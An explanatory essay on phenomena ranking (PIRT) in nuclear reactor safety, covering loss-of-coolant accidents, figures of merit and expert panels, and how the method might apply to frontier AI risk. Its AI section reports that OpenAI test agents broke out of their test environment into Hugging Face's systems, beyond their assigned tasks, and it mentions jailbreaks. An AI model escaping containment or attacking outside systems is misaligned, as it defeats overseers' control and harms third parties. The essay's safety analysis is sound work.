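# Choosing accident scenarios and figures of merit for ranking the phenomena behind frontier AI risk

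## What is a phenomena ranking?

A phenomena identification and ranking table (PIRT), or phenomena ranking for short, is a structured exercise in which experts list the processes and behaviours that can change the course of an accident, such as water flashing to steam when the pressure drops. They then rank each of these phenomena by its effect on the outcome and by how well scientists understand it. Nuclear engineers in the United States brought the method into reactor safety analysis in the 1980s, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, still uses it to guide research and draft requirements.

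An accident in a large reactor sets off far more processes than anyone can study closely. Boyack, Duffey and colleagues (1988), in *Quantifying Reactor Safety Margins*, gave two reasons for ranking them: quantifying the uncertainty of every process would take too many resources, and some processes influence the plant more than others. A ranking lets analysts evaluate the significant contributors and leave the rest.

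A process is significant only in a particular accident, in a particular plant, by a particular measure. The accident is the scenario, a specified course of events with a starting event, phases and a defined system. The measure is the figure of merit, the quantity by which engineers judge the outcome, and the acceptance limit is the value it must not exceed. Without both a scenario and a figure of merit, nobody can say whether the behaviour of a pump outranks the conduction of heat through a fuel pellet. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, still has neither.

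### The accident and its limits

The classic scenario is the loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). The US federal regulation *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors* defines it as a hypothetical accident in which pipes break and coolant escapes faster than the plant's normal makeup system can replace it. The breaks range up to a double-ended rupture of the largest pipe in the system, with water pouring from both ends. A large-break LOCA is at the upper end of this range.

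In a pressurised water reactor, high pressure keeps the cooling water from boiling. The fuel is uranium oxide pellets stacked inside long, thin tubes of zirconium alloy, called cladding. When a large pipe breaks, the pressure drops suddenly, the water flashes to steam, and most of it rushes out of the break (blowdown). The chain reaction stops, but the pellets still hold the heat they had when the pipe broke, and radioactive decay keeps producing more. The emergency core cooling system (ECCS) injects water, which fills the bottom of the vessel (refill) and then rises through the core (reflood). Meanwhile, the fuel rods are surrounded by steam, which cools them poorly, so the cladding heats up.

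Cladding temperature matters because the cladding is the first barrier around the radioactive material, and the cladding's zirconium reacts with steam when hot. The reaction consumes the metal, releases hydrogen and heat, and leaves the cladding brittle. If the cladding shatters when cold water reaches it, the fragments can block the water channels, and the core may lose its shape and become impossible to cool.

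After public hearings in 1973, US regulators adopted five criteria, which took effect in January 1974:

- The calculated peak cladding temperature (PCT), the highest temperature anywhere in the cladding, must not exceed 2200°F (1477 K).
- Oxidation must nowhere exceed 17% of the cladding's original thickness.
- The hydrogen from the reaction must not exceed 1% of what would form if all the cladding around the fuel reacted.
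- The core must keep a geometry that water can cool.
- After the first success of the emergency system, cooling must continue for as long as the remaining radioactivity requires.

Only three of these are numbers. *Review of ECCS Acceptance Criteria and Experimental Basis Evolution* (Armstrong, Pacheco Duarte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the temperature and oxidation limits began as measurable surrogates for coolable geometry, the real concern. PCT is also used to measure errors in the analysis itself. Under the eCFR text, a change or error in the calculation model is significant if it shifts PCT by more than 50°F, and the plant's operator must then report it within 30 days.

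For the first fourteen years, the rule also prescribed how to calculate, with deliberately pessimistic assumptions. Boyack and colleagues reproduce an early study in which analysts removed some of these assumptions one at a time, starting with the one about the reaction of metal with water, then the one about decay heat, then three about the paths of emergency water and steam. The peak temperature in reflood fell by about 700°F (390 K), while the peak in blowdown barely changed. The importance of those assumptions therefore depended on the phase of the accident, even though the plant and the figure of merit were the same.

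The limits have lasted. When the NRC revised the rule in 1988 to permit realistic calculations, it reviewed all five criteria and kept them. NRC's *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling Systems Cladding Acceptance Criteria* (2014) proposed new ones after research identified further mechanisms that embrittle the cladding. McCree (2016), in *Performance-Based Emergency Core Cooling System Requirements and Related Fuel Cladding Acceptance Criteria*, asked the commissioners to approve a final version. But the text of the rule in force in July 2026 shows no amendment since 2007. A broader 2026 proposal, NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, would let applicants offer their own risk-informed alternatives to prescriptive acceptance criteria.

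### The nine steps

The fullest public account of the procedure comes from a reactor that nobody had yet built. The Next Generation Nuclear Plant was a design for a very hot gas-cooled reactor that would make both electricity and hydrogen. Five expert panels, with between three and about a dozen members each, ranked its phenomena for the report published in 2008 as the NRC's *Next Generation Nuclear Plant Phenomena Identification and Ranking Tables (PIRTs)*. They followed nine steps:

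1. Define the issue that creates the need for a ranking.
2. Set the objectives of the exercise.
3. Define the hardware and the scenario.
4. Define the evaluation criterion, which is the figure of merit.
5. Compile and review what is already known.
6. Identify the plausible phenomena.
7. Rank the phenomena by importance.
8. Assess the level of knowledge about each phenomenon.
9. Document the results and the reasons for them.

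Steps 3 and 4 matter most because the panels rank phenomena against what those steps define. In step 3 the panels divided the hardware into systems and components, and could divide a scenario into phases. The accidents they considered included a loss of forced circulation, either with the reactor still under pressure or after it had lost pressure, air or water entering the reactor, and unwanted surges in the nuclear reaction. In step 4 the NRC chose the radiation dose to the public from escaping fission products as the main figure of merit. Each panel then chose subsidiary figures suited to its field.

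Peak cladding temperature could not be the figure of merit for this design, because its fuel was ceramic-coated particles in helium, without the metal tubes that surround fuel in light-water reactors. A figure of merit is specific to a type of machine, so even within nuclear engineering, a different one had to be chosen for the new type of reactor.

For the ranking in step 7, panel members first rated the importance of each phenomenon alone, then discussed their reasons and settled on a collective rating of high, medium or low. They rated knowledge of each phenomenon on a similar scale. They reported phenomena with high importance and low or medium knowledge as the most significant, because important phenomena that are already well understood need less new research.

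Some of the results would surprise an outsider. One panel asked how the hydrogen factory next door could harm the reactor. It judged accidental hydrogen releases the lesser concern because hydrogen is buoyant and disperses. It ranked oxygen, a by-product that the factory might release continuously, as the most important threat because oxygen can stay near the ground and feed a fire. The order might well have been different if the panel had ranked the threats by damage to the hydrogen factory.

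These exercises take months. NRC's *Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table Process* lists three on newer kinds of reactor fuel. Two of them ran for roughly half a year each, from September 2020 to April 2021 and from October 2023 to March 2024. An April 2019 exercise on chromium-coated cladding contributed directly to the agency's interim staff guidance.

### A ranking put to work

A PIRT is usually an early part of something larger. In the method called Code Scaling, Applicability and Uncertainty (CSAU), it is step 3 of 14. The NRC and its contractors built CSAU to support the 1988 rule: plants could now use realistic calculations, but they had to state how uncertain the answer was. ("Code" means the computer program that simulates the accident.)

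Steps 1 and 2 fix the scenario and the plant, and step 3 ranks the phenomena. In steps 4 to 6 analysts freeze one version of the program, so that later edits cannot alter the conclusions, and check that it can calculate the phenomena that ranked high. In steps 7 to 10 they test the program against experiments and look for errors that depend on scale, because many of the experiments use models much smaller than a real plant. In steps 11 to 14 they vary the uncertain inputs, record the effect on the safety criterion and combine everything into one statement of total uncertainty. The PIRT therefore determines which phenomena these later steps examine. If the experts wrongly rank a phenomenon low, analysts are unlikely to catch the mistake later.

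Boyack and colleagues demonstrated the method on a large break in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return water to the reactor vessel. The plant was a Westinghouse design with four cooling loops, and the program was TRAC-PF1/MOD1. Experts ranked the phenomena by judgement and by a formal decision procedure, the Analytical Hierarchical Process. Six dominated:

- **Break flow:** the rate at which coolant escapes.
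- **Stored energy and fuel response:** the heat in the pellets at the moment of the break, and how fast it reaches the cladding.
- **Pump two-phase flow:** the behaviour of the coolant pumps when a mixture of steam and water runs through them.
- **Steam binding:** a back-pressure of steam that slows the water rising through the core.
- **ECCS bypass:** emergency water that sweeps around the vessel and out of the break without cooling anything.
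- **Non-condensable gas:** chiefly nitrogen that arrives with the emergency water.

Steam binding and ECCS bypass matter only after the blowdown. This is a second case where a phenomenon's importance depends on the phase of the accident, and here the dependence appears in the ranking itself.

The analysts translated these phenomena into parameters that they could vary in the program, such as the conductivity of the fuel. They based their statistics on 184 calculated points: 22 changed a single parameter, 98 changed two, 57 changed three and 7 changed four. They fitted response surfaces, simple formulas that approximate the program's output, to these points and drew 50,000 random samples to find the temperature that the peak would stay below in 95% of cases. For effects that the program could not model, or that required too many resources to model, they estimated separate corrections, called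 biases, and added them at the end.

| | Blowdown peak | First reflood peak | Second reflood peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% PCT from sampling | 1447°F | 1399°F | 1336°F |
| Separate biases | +110°F | +84°F | +236°F |
| 95% PCT including biases | 1557°F | 1483°F | 1572°F |

The final figure was 1572°F (1129 K), 628°F below the limit. Adding the biases moved the highest temperature from the blowdown peak to the second reflood peak. Most of the shift came from a heat-transfer formula that the programmers had implemented in a non-conservative way, which added 160°F, and from steam binding, which the program modelled poorly and which added 106°F. Boyack and colleagues attribute both to defects in the program that better models could remove. The ranking of the three peaks therefore partly reflected flaws in the program rather than the behaviour of the reactor.

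The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), an expert body that advises the NRC, endorsed the method in its *Code Scaling, Applicability, and Uncertainty (CSAU) Methodology* (1989). One member, Harold Lewis, thought his colleagues were too generous. "Sensitivity is not uncertainty," he wrote. Varying an input shows how much the answer changes, but it gives the likely error only if someone already knows how uncertain the input is. Lewis wanted to know the probability that the true temperature would be 100°F above the prediction, and he did not think CSAU could provide it. He had a point, since the team had assumed that every value within a parameter's range was equally likely, having found no reason in the experimental literature to prefer another distribution. His objection weakens the 95% figure more than the PIRT, which only has to identify what deserves study, but it is still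 a reason not to treat a rank as a measurement.

The demonstration evaluated only one of the five legal criteria, peak cladding temperature (PCT). Boyack and colleagues argued that this focus was warranted as long as the 95% value of PCT, including biases, stayed below the temperatures at which the cladding begins to oxidize and generate hydrogen. Below those temperatures, there is practically no oxidation or hydrogen to calculate, so PCT can represent all three criteria. The team considered the condition met at 1572°F.

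The shortcut would have failed in a hotter accident, and the ranking might have changed. Oxidation depends on how long the metal stays hot as well as how hot it gets, so phenomena that delay the quenching of the rods would have mattered more relative to those that raise the peak temperature. A low peak in the first minutes also doesn't ensure long-term cooling, because the pumps might not still be running weeks later.

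### The terms on the AI side

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a paper from February 2026, describes frontier AI systems as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A frontier model is the trained network at the core of such a system. The paper also points to a lack of stable scientific consensus, which it attributes to the pace of technical change. As a result, many entries in a PIRT would presumably score low for knowledge at step 8.

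Developers manage the risks of these models through safety frameworks, documents that set out the dangers a company will watch for and the protections it will add. Many contain capability thresholds, levels of ability at which the company must have stronger safeguards in place. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they share an outline but differ substantially. For example, NVIDIA and Cohere emphasised risks specific to particular domains, while xAI and Magic relied on quantitative benchmarks far more than most. Unlike reactor operators, who work to one legal list of five criteria, AI developers have no common list.

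Developers run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, to learn whether it has reached a threshold. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes three kinds. Relative assessments compare models on standard benchmarks. Bottleneck assessments test the abilities that experts consider most relevant to a given risk. Threat simulations place the model in a realistic version of the dangerous situation. Threat simulations are the closest to a scenario in the nuclear sense, but a test environment is not a specified accident with phases and an outcome measure.

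Propensity and uplift are worth measuring as well as ability. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* describes safety evaluations as measuring "capabilities or behaviors", and the difference matters for any ranking. Propensity is how often a model does something when it has the opportunity. A model might be able to break into a computer in every test that calls for it, yet almost never try unprompted. Uplift is how much AI assistance increases a person's success, speed or scale, compared with the same person working without it. It depends on both the person and the model, so no test of the model alone can measure it fully.

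In these terms, a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get round its refusals, would count as a phenomenon because it can change how an attempted misuse turns out. A propensity to act without authorisation would also count. No published source applies the terms to AI in this way. The analogy is loose because a model's behaviour can change with each new version, whereas the chemistry of zirconium and steam stays the same.

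AI researchers have mainly borrowed a different tool from reactor safety, probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how likely accidents are by tracing chains of failures. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) draws on the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of this approach for a complex engineered system, but warns that it fits AI poorly without significant adaptation. Language models can fail in ways that hide the error, and their decision logic is opaque. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) offers one such adaptation, in which assessors identify hazards systematically, trace paths from a system's characteristics to harm in society, and assign bands of risk instead of exact probabilities. It aims to cover the whole range of hazards, whereas a PIRT starts from one accident and one figure of merit.

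*From nuclear safety to LLM security* (2025) comes closer to a PIRT. It catalogues non-probabilistic strategies for protecting systems built on language models, one of which is to convene experts in a phenomenon and ask for their recommendation. That is part of a PIRT, but the strategy includes no figure of merit and no ranking. Brief searches of preprints and the wider web, repeated in October 2026, found no published PIRT for a frontier AI system, though a developer or a government institute may hold an unreleased one.

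## How did nuclear engineers choose a figure of merit?

For commercial reactors, federal regulation had made peak cladding temperature a measure of safety before anyone ranked phenomena. Engineers studying the L-Reactor, at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, had to choose a measure themselves. The L-Reactor was a production reactor, built to make nuclear material for weapons, and it differed from a power plant in its fuel, its piping and the direction water flowed past the fuel. Hanson, Wilson and colleagues listed the four criteria they considered, with an advantage and a disadvantage for each, in *Development of a PIRT (Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table)* (1989).

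### The L-Reactor's four candidates

Six loops circulated the L-Reactor's water. Pumps drew it from the bottom of a tank about 5 metres across and pushed it through heat exchangers into the water plenum, a shallow chamber above the tank. It then ran down through the fuel assemblies and back into the tank. In the accident that Hanson and colleagues specified, a pipe breaks completely in one of the four loops that receive emergency water. One of the other three injection points also fails, leaving two that work.

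They split the accident into two phases. The first lasts roughly two seconds, when the reactor has not yet shut down and less water reaches the fuel assemblies nearest the fault. Above a certain power level, the flow through an assembly can then become unstable, and the fuel may overheat and melt in places. In the second phase, emergency water arrives, but too little of it may reach some of the assemblies. Local boiling can impede it, and air drawn into the assemblies slows the flow and weakens heat transfer.

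For the first phase, the candidates were:

| Criterion | Advantage | Disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Coolable geometry | Restricts reactor power least | Probably too few experimental data to evaluate its uncertainty |
| Maximum surface temperature | Next least restrictive | Probably too few data, as above |
| Onset of significant voids | Enough data very probably exist, or soon will | May restrict power more than eventually desired |
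| Onset of nucleate boiling | Enough data exist | Overly restrictive |

Nucleate boiling is the formation of steam bubbles on a hot surface, and voids are steam within the water. From bottom to top, the rows of the table roughly follow the course of the accident: bubbles form on the metal, steam builds up in the channel, the metal overheats, and finally the core loses its shape. A criterion late in that sequence rules out little except the damage itself, so the reactor can run at high power. Choosing an earlier criterion is more cautious but lowers the allowed power, because it also rules out conditions that might have done no harm.

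For the first phase, the group agreed on the onset of significant voids as the figure of merit. Their real concern was coolable geometry, as it had been behind the commercial limits, but there was little prospect of enough experiments to show how uncertain a calculation of it would be. For the second phase, they used dry-out, the point at which the fuel surface loses contact with liquid water, and defined it conservatively as a wall temperature 10°C above the boiling point. They recognised that fuel might safely pass that point, but again doubted that the evidence to prove it would be readily available, so they adopted dry-out "at least for the initial application".

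Data counted for so much because the ranking was the first part of a CSAU analysis, which has to end in a statement of total uncertainty. A criterion whose uncertainty nobody could evaluate would have been useless for that. The choice was also safe. Since voids come before overheating, a reactor that avoids significant voids should also avoid the damage. Choosing the measurable criterion therefore meant giving up some reactor power rather than overlooking a danger. A surrogate chosen for its data won't always err on the side of safety.

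### What changed between the two phases

The group ranked each phenomenon from 1 to 9 for its influence on the criterion, with 7 and above counting as high and 3 and below as low. Some of the ranks moved a good deal between the phases:

| Phenomenon | First phase (voids) | Second phase (dry-out) |
|---|---|---|
| Flashing in the fuel assembly | 9 | No entry |
| Nucleate boiling in water below its boiling point | 9 | No entry |
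| Delay of the safety rods | 8 | No entry |
| Rate of water flow out of the break | 7 | 3 |
| Distribution of flow among the channels of an assembly | 7 | 9 |
| Pump performance | 5 | 7 |
| Pressure distribution in the water plenum | 6 | 5 |
| Distribution of water level in the plenum | No entry | 8 |

The second table survives only in a poor scan, and reading the rank for break flow as 3 depends on the order of the rows. The entries in the two tables also don't match exactly, because in the second phase the group separated the flow of water through the break from the flow of air and from the flow regime, the pattern in which steam, air and water move together. The flow regime ranked 5, so the break still had some importance.

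The phase changed along with the criterion, so the change of criterion may not explain these shifts. The delay of the safety rods matters while the reactor is still running, but they have shut it down by the second phase, so their entry would probably have disappeared under any criterion. Flashing is a better candidate for an effect of the criterion. It produces steam directly, and the first criterion marks the point where steam becomes significant, so a high rank follows almost from the definition. Had the group used maximum surface temperature, phenomena that carry heat out of the fuel might have ranked closer to flashing. To find out, someone would have to rank the same phase separately against each criterion.

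The exercise narrowed the work. About 27% of the plausible phenomena ranked 5 or higher, and Hanson and colleagues expected those to drive the reactor's response.

### Three panels and a rule for disputes

Hanson and colleagues used three panels to expose errors of judgement. The first had members from universities, industry and national laboratories other than Savannah River. The second had senior analysts from the Idaho National Engineering Laboratory, and the third had Savannah River's own staff. Panel members could share plant data, experimental results and simulations, but each panel produced its own ranking.

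Each panel first ranked the components of the reactor, then the phenomena within each component. The panel combined these rankings into one for the whole system using the Analytic Hierarchy Process, the same formal procedure as in the CSAU demonstration, which also flagged inconsistent judgements. The process combines opinions and adds no new evidence about the reactor.

The first panel then compared the results. It ignored small differences, meaning ranks that all fell in the same band or lay within one point of each other. It settled most of the larger ones by technical argument and by reconciling differences in the criteria that the panels had applied. Three of these disagreements had quite different causes:

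- The Savannah River panel gave flashing a 3 because its members thought it unlikely in the first phase. The other panels gave it 8 and 9. Savannah River accepted a high rank pending confirmation, and the final figure was 9.
- The Idaho panel gave the pressure distribution in the plenum a 9, against 5 and 6 from the others. On reflection, its members decided that trouble with a computer program in another task had influenced them. The final rank was 6.
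- Savannah River gave the flow in the septifoil, a housing for control rods, a 9. Its members had raised the rank because the same phenomenon occurred in many components, which the later calculation would account for anyway. They lowered it to 2.

Of the three disputes, one was about the physics, one came from a faulty tool, and one came from a misunderstanding of the procedure. A single panel might have published any of the three outlying ranks.

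In the few cases where the group could not resolve a disagreement, it kept the disputed phenomenon on the list and set a disputed rank at its highest value. This caution makes sense because later steps concentrate on the phenomena that rank high, and missing an important one can undermine the whole analysis, which is worse than wasting money on an unnecessary study. But the rule also means that disagreement can raise a phenomenon's rank, and a reader of the final table cannot tell whether everyone agreed on a 9 or one panel would have given it a 3.

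Later exercises rated the importance of a phenomenon separately from how much was known about it. NRC's *Burnup Credit PIRT Report* (2002) notes that panel members in earlier work tended to call a phenomenon important because they knew little about it. The burnup panel therefore rated knowledge in a separate step, which Wilson and Boyack's general account of the method, *The role of the PIRT process in experiments, code development and code applications* (1998), had not included. The panel had 16 members, too many to agree on a single rank through discussion, so the report gives the number of votes for high, medium and low. Members voted only where they had a firm opinion.

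*A Phenomena Identification and Ranking Table (PIRT) Exercise for Nuclear Power Plant Fire Modeling Applications* (Olivier and Nowlen, 2008) describes a panel of seven fire scientists. According to the full NRC report, the moderator looked for agreement but did not force it, and recorded the reasons when members differed. The panel could also mark a phenomenon "uncertain" if it was potentially important and needed a sensitivity study or an exploratory experiment. Experts disagree widely about frontier AI, so published votes and an "uncertain" mark would preserve more information than the L-Reactor rule, although there is no sign that anyone has tried either on an AI system.

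### Different questions, different figures

The NRC's burnup panel wanted to know what keeps used fuel safe in transit. Until shortly before, the NRC had approved transport casks as though the fuel inside were fresh. This was safe but led to overly conservative designs, because used fuel sustains a chain reaction less easily. Taking account of that difference is called "burnup credit". The panel chose the neutron multiplication factor as its main figure of merit because it determines whether a chain reaction can sustain itself. The factor is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the previous one, and when it is below 1 the reaction dies out.

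The scenario gave unusually little detail. An accident breaks the seals of a cask holding 32 fuel assemblies, and water from a river or lake fills it. The NRC did not specify how the accident happens or how probable it is, and the panel chose to leave out fuel damage. The panel could still rank phenomena because the cask's final condition was enough to define the physics. It rated three areas as highly important but relatively poorly understood: the neutron absorption of the fission products, the distribution of burnup along the length of the fuel, and the nuclear data called cross sections.

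The same panel then used a second figure of merit, the value of each type of experiment for checking the calculations. This changed what the panel ranked from physical phenomena to measurements. It rated chemical analysis of used fuel as valuable and wanted more of it.

Severe accidents need different figures of merit. NRC's *Phenomena Identification Ranking Tables for Accident Tolerant Fuel Designs Applicable to Severe Accident Conditions* (2021) covers new fuels and claddings in accidents that go on to melt the core. The main figures of merit were the quantity of combustible gas and the amount of fission products released into the containment (the building around the reactor). PCT would be of little use here, since the cladding fails before much of the accident takes place. The list of phenomena therefore changed too, and includes the capture of fission products in pools of water and the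 erosion of concrete by the molten core, which happen hours too late to affect how hot the cladding gets.

For fires, the figure of merit changed from one scenario to the next. In a control-room fire, Olivier and Nowlen asked the panel to rank phenomena by how much they mattered for predicting when the operators would have to abandon the room. In other scenarios, the figure was often damage to cables or equipment. Some variations kept most of the scenario but changed the figure, for example from the spread of smoke into adjacent areas to the collapse of exposed structural steel. Comparing such a pair comes closer to isolating the effect of the figure than comparing the two phases of the L-Reactor does. Smoke spread presumably depends heavily on openings and ventilation, while steel collapses because of the heat that reaches it.

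Even for a large-break LOCA, analysts do not always rely on PCT alone. Szilard, Frepoli and colleagues (2015), in *Industry Application Emergency Core Cooling System Cladding Acceptance Criteria Early Demonstration*, analysed one using three figures of merit: PCT, the share of the cladding consumed by oxidation, and oxidation across the whole core. They were preparing for the NRC's proposed cladding rule, under which the oxidation limit would depend on how much hydrogen the cladding had absorbed in service. The hottest rod would then not necessarily be the one closest to its limit, so analysts might have to examine rods of many ages.

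Sometimes the usual figure fails because of how an experiment works. Takeda (2019), in *Uncertainty Analysis of ROSA/LSTF Test*, analysed a 2006 Japan Atomic Energy Agency test that used a scale model of a reactor with electrically heated rods instead of fuel. The test simulated a small break in which the reactor failed to shut down and the high-pressure emergency injection also failed. After about 1,620 seconds, the rods' cladding passed 873 K, and an automatic system cut the power to protect the equipment. The temperature peaked at 904 K about 200 seconds later.

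That peak depended mainly on when the protection had activated. Without it the rods would have become hotter, but the test could not show how much hotter. Takeda therefore ranked the phenomena by their effect on the cladding temperature at a certain time while the core was uncovered. The flow through the break, the decay heat and the water level in the core ranked high. Water held up in the steam generators ranked only medium, because it had drained away before the core was uncovered. One analyst made this ranking, with no panel to challenge it, but it addresses the general problem that a safeguard acting during a test can hide the quantity the test should measure.

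Core damage frequency is a much broader measure than any of these figures. It is the expected number of accidents that seriously damage the core per year of reactor operation, added up over all the accident sequences in a probabilistic risk assessment. US regulators use it as a surrogate for the risk of cancer deaths among people who live near a plant. Because the calculation stops at core damage, analysts don't have to model how the containment fails, where the wind blows and how quickly people evacuate.

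Core damage frequency is a convenient surrogate, but it does not measure harm to the public. At Three Mile Island in 1979, about half of the core melted, yet the containment held and the public received very small doses. That accident counts the same toward core damage frequency as one that contaminates a region. Regulators therefore pair it with a second surrogate, the frequency of large early releases, which they use for the risk of prompt deaths. Neither surrogate is well suited to ranking phenomena within one accident, because a panel would need the entire risk assessment to see how much a single phenomenon changed the total.

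### Five tests for a figure of merit

These choices suggest five tests. A figure of merit should have a known link to harm, be measurable with available experiments, vary on a continuous scale, have an acceptance limit, and be predictable by a model. These tests come from the exercises, not from Regulatory Guide 1.203, *Transient and Accident Analysis Methods*, to which NRC review guidance refers industry for formal advice on analysing accidents. Hanson and colleagues state the measurability test explicitly, and the other four are inferences from what the panels and regulators did. Applying any of them to AI is a further inference not found in these nuclear sources.

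**A known link to harm.** The burnup panel's figure has the clearest link, because the multiplication factor determines whether the dangerous event, a self-sustaining chain reaction, can happen. Under the L-Reactor's criterion, avoiding significant voids should prevent damage, but the appearance of such voids doesn't show that damage will follow. The criterion is therefore adequate as a safety limit but not for estimating how much harm to expect. Core damage frequency has the same weakness when the containment holds.

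**Measurability with available experiments.** This criterion decided the L-Reactor case. Hanson and colleagues wanted a quantity that could be measured with enough data to evaluate the uncertainty of the result. The Japanese test shows that the experiment must also let the quantity develop without a safeguard interrupting it, or else the analyst must choose a point before the safeguard acts.

A continuous figure of merit lets a panel distinguish a phenomenon that nearly changes the outcome from one that has no effect, which a yes-or-no figure does not. The NRC burnup panel ranked a phenomenon as high importance if varying it over a typical range changed the multiplication factor by more than 2%, medium if the change was between 0.5% and 2%, and low if it was smaller. The panel formally adopted these boundaries only when the ranking was nearly finished, though members had used them implicitly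 from the start. The power at which significant voids appear is also continuous, even though their onset looks like a yes-or-no figure, and the L-Reactor group planned to judge its safety margins as a function of power.

An **acceptance limit** lets a regulator set a required result and leave the method open. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (2024) calls this performance-based regulation, in contrast to prescriptive rules, which dictate the method. A panel can rank phenomena and decide what to study without a limit, but it needs one to decide that a system is safe enough. The burnup panel, for example, deliberately ranked influences on the actual multiplication factor and did not consider whether a cask would meet an acceptance criterion.

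A figure of merit needs a model that can predict it. The fire exercise included this requirement by defining each figure of merit as a goal for fire-modelling tools to achieve. The panel rated model adequacy high only where at least one mature model could represent a phenomenon over the full range of the application. A low rating meant that the form of the model was still unknown or speculative. The panel also rated the available data and, where they fell short, the feasibility of collecting more.

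A model can distort a panel's rankings, as the Idaho panel found when a faulty program raised one phenomenon's rank to 9. Hanson and colleagues call consciously rejecting such influence a key feature of the method. An expert panel can rank phenomena before a good model exists, which is often the reason for convening the panel, but nobody can check the ranks by calculation until there is a model.

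## What could take the place of the loss-of-coolant accident?

The engineers who argued over voids, dry-out and neutron multiplication already had an accident to work from. The classic one was the large-break loss-of-coolant accident (LOCA). It started with a pipe break, happened in a specified plant, such as the four-loop Westinghouse design in the CSAU demonstration, and divided into phases. It also had a limiting case, the double-ended rupture of the largest pipe, which was meant to be so severe that a plant able to survive it would survive milder breaks too.

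The starting event and phases of a loss-of-coolant accident have reasonable counterparts in a frontier AI system. The equivalent of the plant is harder to define, and a limiting case probably doesn't exist. No published source makes this comparison, so any match between the two fields is an extrapolation.

Unlike a pipe break, which anyone can confirm by looking at the pipe, an AI accident may start with something that looks like ordinary use. For example, someone might make an innocently worded first request for help with a harmful project, or a developer might give an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks by using software tools) a task that happens to be impossible. A panel would therefore have to choose the starting event by convention, much as the burnup panel started from a flooded cask without asking how the accident had happened.

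### What counts as the plant

In an AI scenario, the plant would have to include the model version, its tools and safeguards, the people who use it and the setting in which they use it. The model alone is too small a unit because, as Mylius (2025) points out in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, a deployed system also contains input filters, output monitors, identity checks and incident response procedures, and its safety depends on how these interact. The scope of *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* is wider and includes downstream uses and the economic and political surroundings. A panel could not rank phenomena in a plant that large, so it would have to choose one deployment and leave out the rest.

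Even then, the ranking might not hold for the next version of the model. Fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how a model makes decisions, and *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* compares assessing AI to modelling a controller whose logic could rewrite itself while it runs.

A panel would be unwise to carry a ranking from one model to another just because they are about the same size. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two models took part, GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI says the internal model was the main driver, although the two were comparable in scale. Part of the difference might come from how many agents ran on each model.

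According to OpenAI's August 2026 technical report, the internal model had also been trained while a flaw in OpenAI's setup already let agents pass messages to one another. Some of its behaviour may therefore have come from its training environment, which a description of the finished model would leave out.

The plant also includes its safeguards. The tests ran without the filters and automatic review that protect OpenAI's public products, and OpenAI maintains that its production guardrails would have identified the activity as unsafe. If so, a panel would rank those guardrails near the top for a public product but leave them out of the ranking for the test environment, where they were absent.

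The NRC's recent rankings for reactor fuel took about half a year each, and a developer may well replace its model in that time. To keep up, a panel could record which features of the plant each rank depends on, then review only the ranks that a new version affects. An update probably wouldn't change the rank for how quickly staff respond to an alarm, but it might change the rank for the model's persistence.

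### One scenario written out

The illustrative template below covers misuse by an outsider. It is filled in only far enough to show what a panel would need before it could start ranking phenomena.

| Field | What the panel must fix | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | Skill, resources and intent | One person with basic technical training and no organisation behind them, who intends serious harm |
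| Starting event | The moment at which the analysis begins | The person first asks the model for help |
| System | Model version, tools, safeguards, users and deployment | A named version of a public chatbot with web search, with its refusal training, filters and account checks as they stood on the day of release |
| Phases | Boundaries that an observer could recognise | Getting help despite the safeguards; planning; practical work; the attempt itself |
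| End state | The point at which the analysis stops | The attempt succeeds, it fails, or the authorities stop it |

Dividing the scenario into phases would help, as it does for a reactor, because different phenomena matter in different phases. Resistance to jailbreaks matters most while the person is trying to get help, and the accuracy of the model's advice matters most once practical work begins. But the phases of a LOCA follow a physical sequence, while a person whose practical work fails can go back to planning or to the chatbot. The specification would therefore have to state whether repeated attempts count.

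The end state limits the choice of figure of merit. If the analysis stops when the person has a workable plan, the panel cannot rank phenomena by casualties. It would need a surrogate measure, as regulators do when their analysis stops at core damage. Most tests of AI misuse have to stop early because nobody is allowed to carry out the real attempt.

### Is there a limiting case?

A limiting case works best when severity increases along one dimension and the same protection deals with every case. Pipe breaks nearly meet these conditions, because they range from small to large and the emergency cooling system responds to all of them. But the largest break never covered every kind of accident. At Three Mile Island, water escaped slowly through a relief valve stuck open, and the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency injection. Operators have time to make that kind of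 mistake in a slow leak, but hardly any in the first minutes of a large rupture.

The obvious candidate for AI combines the most capable model, no safeguards and the most skilled attacker, but it is a poor scenario for ranking phenomena. Developers already test something like the first two conditions. OpenAI runs its cyber evaluations without the filters on its public products to estimate the most a model can do, which is a useful upper bound. But if the model has no safeguards, nobody needs a jailbreak, so the table would omit resistance to jailbreaks. The most skilled attacker is also a doubtful choice, because an expert may gain less from the model's help than a beginner would.

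A more serious obstacle is that misuse by an outsider and action by the model itself depend on different phenomena. In misuse, the model is dangerous because it does what a person asks. At Hugging Face, no outsider had asked for anything, and the agents acknowledged in their recorded reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. Resistance to jailbreaks would rank high for misuse and near the bottom for the Hugging Face incident, while a tendency to keep trying when a task is impossible would probably rank the other way round.

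The protections differ too. Identity checks on customers help prevent misuse but don't stop an agent that the developer itself launched, while sealing off a test network helps only with the agent. A system could therefore pass the hardest misuse scenario and still fail an easy one involving the developer's own agent.

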